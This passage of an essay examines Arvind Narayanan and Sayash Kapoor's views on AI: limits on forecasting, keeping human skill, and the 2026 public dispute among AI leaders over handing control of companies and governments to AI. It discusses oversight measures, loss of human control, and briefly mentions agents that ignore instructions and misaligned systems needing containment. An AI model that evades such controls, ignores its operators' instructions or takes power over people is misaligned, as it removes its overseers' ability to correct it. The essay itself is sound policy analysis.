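AI can't outdo people at a task they already do about as well as anyone could. Narayanan thinks many tasks are like this, but his example, an exact weather forecast for a year ahead, is an extreme case. Forecasts for the coming week have improved for decades, so the fact that no one can predict the exact weather a year ahead is weak evidence that people are near the limit on useful forecasts.

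In the April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have high "irreducible error", which is error due to chance that no amount of skill can remove.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the score averages

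(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and lower is better. Skill can reduce only the first term. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who always says 60% averages 0.22. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and there are far fewer national elections than that in a year.

Tests with many smaller questions can avoid this problem. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better, and the best language model scored 0.101. It projected that models would catch up around November 2026 if the trend continued. Models have improved a great deal since that report, so people may no longer be ahead.

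The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. An election may look like a toss-up to someone who has only the polls, but not to someone who knows that one candidate is about to withdraw. An AI system that reads far more than any team could might therefore reduce error that looked irreducible. Narayanan and Kapoor also said it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If AI won only because its probabilities were better calibrated, they could argue that this did not count.

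The prediction about persuasion is even harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a well-known study in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. A proper test would require persuading people to do themselves real harm, which few ethics boards would allow.

### Ten hours a week

Narayanan presented his advice as personal reflections and told the audience that everyone should choose their own path. The advice is one successful professor's account of what seems to work, and he offered no measurements to support it.

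Narayanan spends about ten hours a week trying new ways of working and learning new topics, which he thinks of as reinvesting the time AI saves him. He distinguishes the floor, which is what AI can do on its own, from the ceiling, which is what a person can do with its help. Better models raise the floor, but he thinks the ceiling rises only if people make the effort to take on projects that were too ambitious before. If he isn't exhausted at the end of the day, he concludes that he has given too much work to AI and sacrificed long-term growth for short-term productivity.

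He also has two rules for staying in control. He resists treating an agent as a black box that takes a request and returns a result, because he thinks people who do this gradually give up control. And he tries to master a task before he uses AI for it, because using AI for something he is not yet good at would make him lose what little skill he had. He calls this process the "dependence spiral".

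Nobody can follow the first rule completely. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their essay that if a person has to approve every action an AI system takes, the person tends to approve actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins. They preferred lighter controls, such as alerts when a system behaves unexpectedly, strict limits on what it can access, and actions that people can undo. The rule about mastering tasks is easier to test, because several studies have measured how people's skills change when they use AI.

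### What people learn when AI helps

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with people learning a new programming tool. According to Anthropic, the participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used the programming language Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others had none. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

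The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, a skill people need to check code that AI writes. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial also recorded how people used the assistant.

| How the engineers used AI | Engineers | Average time | Quiz score |
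|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the bugs | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

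The 12 engineers who used AI to understand the material averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 who left the thinking to it averaged about 33%. The engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers or more interested in learning. Still, the pattern suggests that Narayanan's rule is stricter than it needs to be. People may be able to use AI before they have mastered a task if they ask it to explain the work and don't just take the answer.

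*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, summarises a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that used Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT to examine the ordinary work of 36,000 GitHub users. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. This fits the rule well, since AI was more useful to people who already had the skill. But the ChatGPT of 2023 made many more mistakes than current models, and beginners would have found them hard to spot.

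People who master a task before they start using AI may still soon lose some of their skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using AI to detect growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

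The researchers did not assign patients at random, so changes in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients could also explain the decline. If AI did cause the decline, experts also need regular practice without AI, a recommendation Narayanan did not make.

Nobody knows how common such losses are. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while data on how people use AI cover far more people but don't show whether they are learning. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task, so it can't show what the engineers remembered months later.

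### Who has the time

Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week. Professors have more freedom than most employees to decide how to spend their day, and learning new topics is part of their job.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the 1.46-fold gain from AI meant that a developer could have done what used to be 40 hours of work in about 27 and spent more than 12 hours a week learning. But management had already set a target of doubled output, which took up the time that AI saved.

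Junior staff are in the hardest position. Anthropic warns that deadlines and pressure from employers may lead them to finish tasks with AI as fast as possible and never learn to debug. Senior engineers were paid while they learned because their employers had no other way to get the work done. At least until something breaks, a beginner who follows Narayanan's rule today will look slow beside a colleague who delegates everything to AI.

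Employers or regulators could change this. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. One reader of the transcript observed that a crane operator also has regular training, a licence and an insured employer. If people who supervise AI in important jobs had to meet similar requirements, employers would have a reason to pay for the ten hours.

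### Companies that AI runs

Narayanan wants society as a whole to stay in control too. He objects to AI systems owning and running companies, even if the systems are aligned, because he thinks this would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government. He said that people who treat that future as inevitable and rely on alignment to make it safe seemed to him to be "against safety, not for safety".

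Many alignment researchers do not hold the view Narayanan attacked. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects some of their answers. Jan Leike denies that people in the field have quietly agreed to hand control to AI. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge, with aligned AI systems helping them monitor and contain misaligned ones. Apollo Research wants governments to be told how much AI companies have automated their own research. Alignment is useful to these researchers even if no AI system ever owns a company, because an owner can't direct a business through agents that ignore instructions.

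Barak accepts, however, that people would soon lose control on the current path. His plan also requires a limit on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know how to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from not building superintelligence, every plan he knows of either ends in a handover or is at least as bad. Narayanan is more hopeful because he thinks policy and politics can keep even very capable AI from gaining power.

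He and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, since AI that nobody controls properly makes too many errors to be good business. That is true only while people reduce the errors. In many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the AI was better at the task and a person who could overrule it made the results worse. On tasks like these, companies would make more money by removing the person, so keeping people in control would depend mostly on laws.

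### The dispute among AI leaders

In autumn 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue about this in public. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described the problem in a Harvard lecture in October and published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* in November. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that the industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments, because people think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball rejects this view. Like Narayanan, he pointed out that employment has held up much better than people who believe AI will rapidly replace workers would have predicted.

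*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. This person saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI system, and thought it was at least better than everyone dying. According to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026), Teslo also estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover to AI.

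On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills also listed past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people, which is almost the reverse of Narayanan's picture of researchers in charge. But Amodei also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both defended human control.

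Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks giving it more autonomy in tasks such as driving or designing cancer drugs would often save lives. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

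The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe his denial, while Mowshowitz thinks it matches what he has always said in public. Either way, Amodei's distinction doesn't settle the case that worries Narayanan, because an AI system that hires and fires people both does a task for the company's owners and governs everyone who works there.

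Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would turn Narayanan's race into a rule that AI could advance only as far as people kept up. Downes (2026) reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He adds that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a metric that normally measures how well a model predicts text. The rule would also need a measure of what people can do with AI's help.

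Competition could make any limit harder to maintain. Ball said at Harvard that he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".
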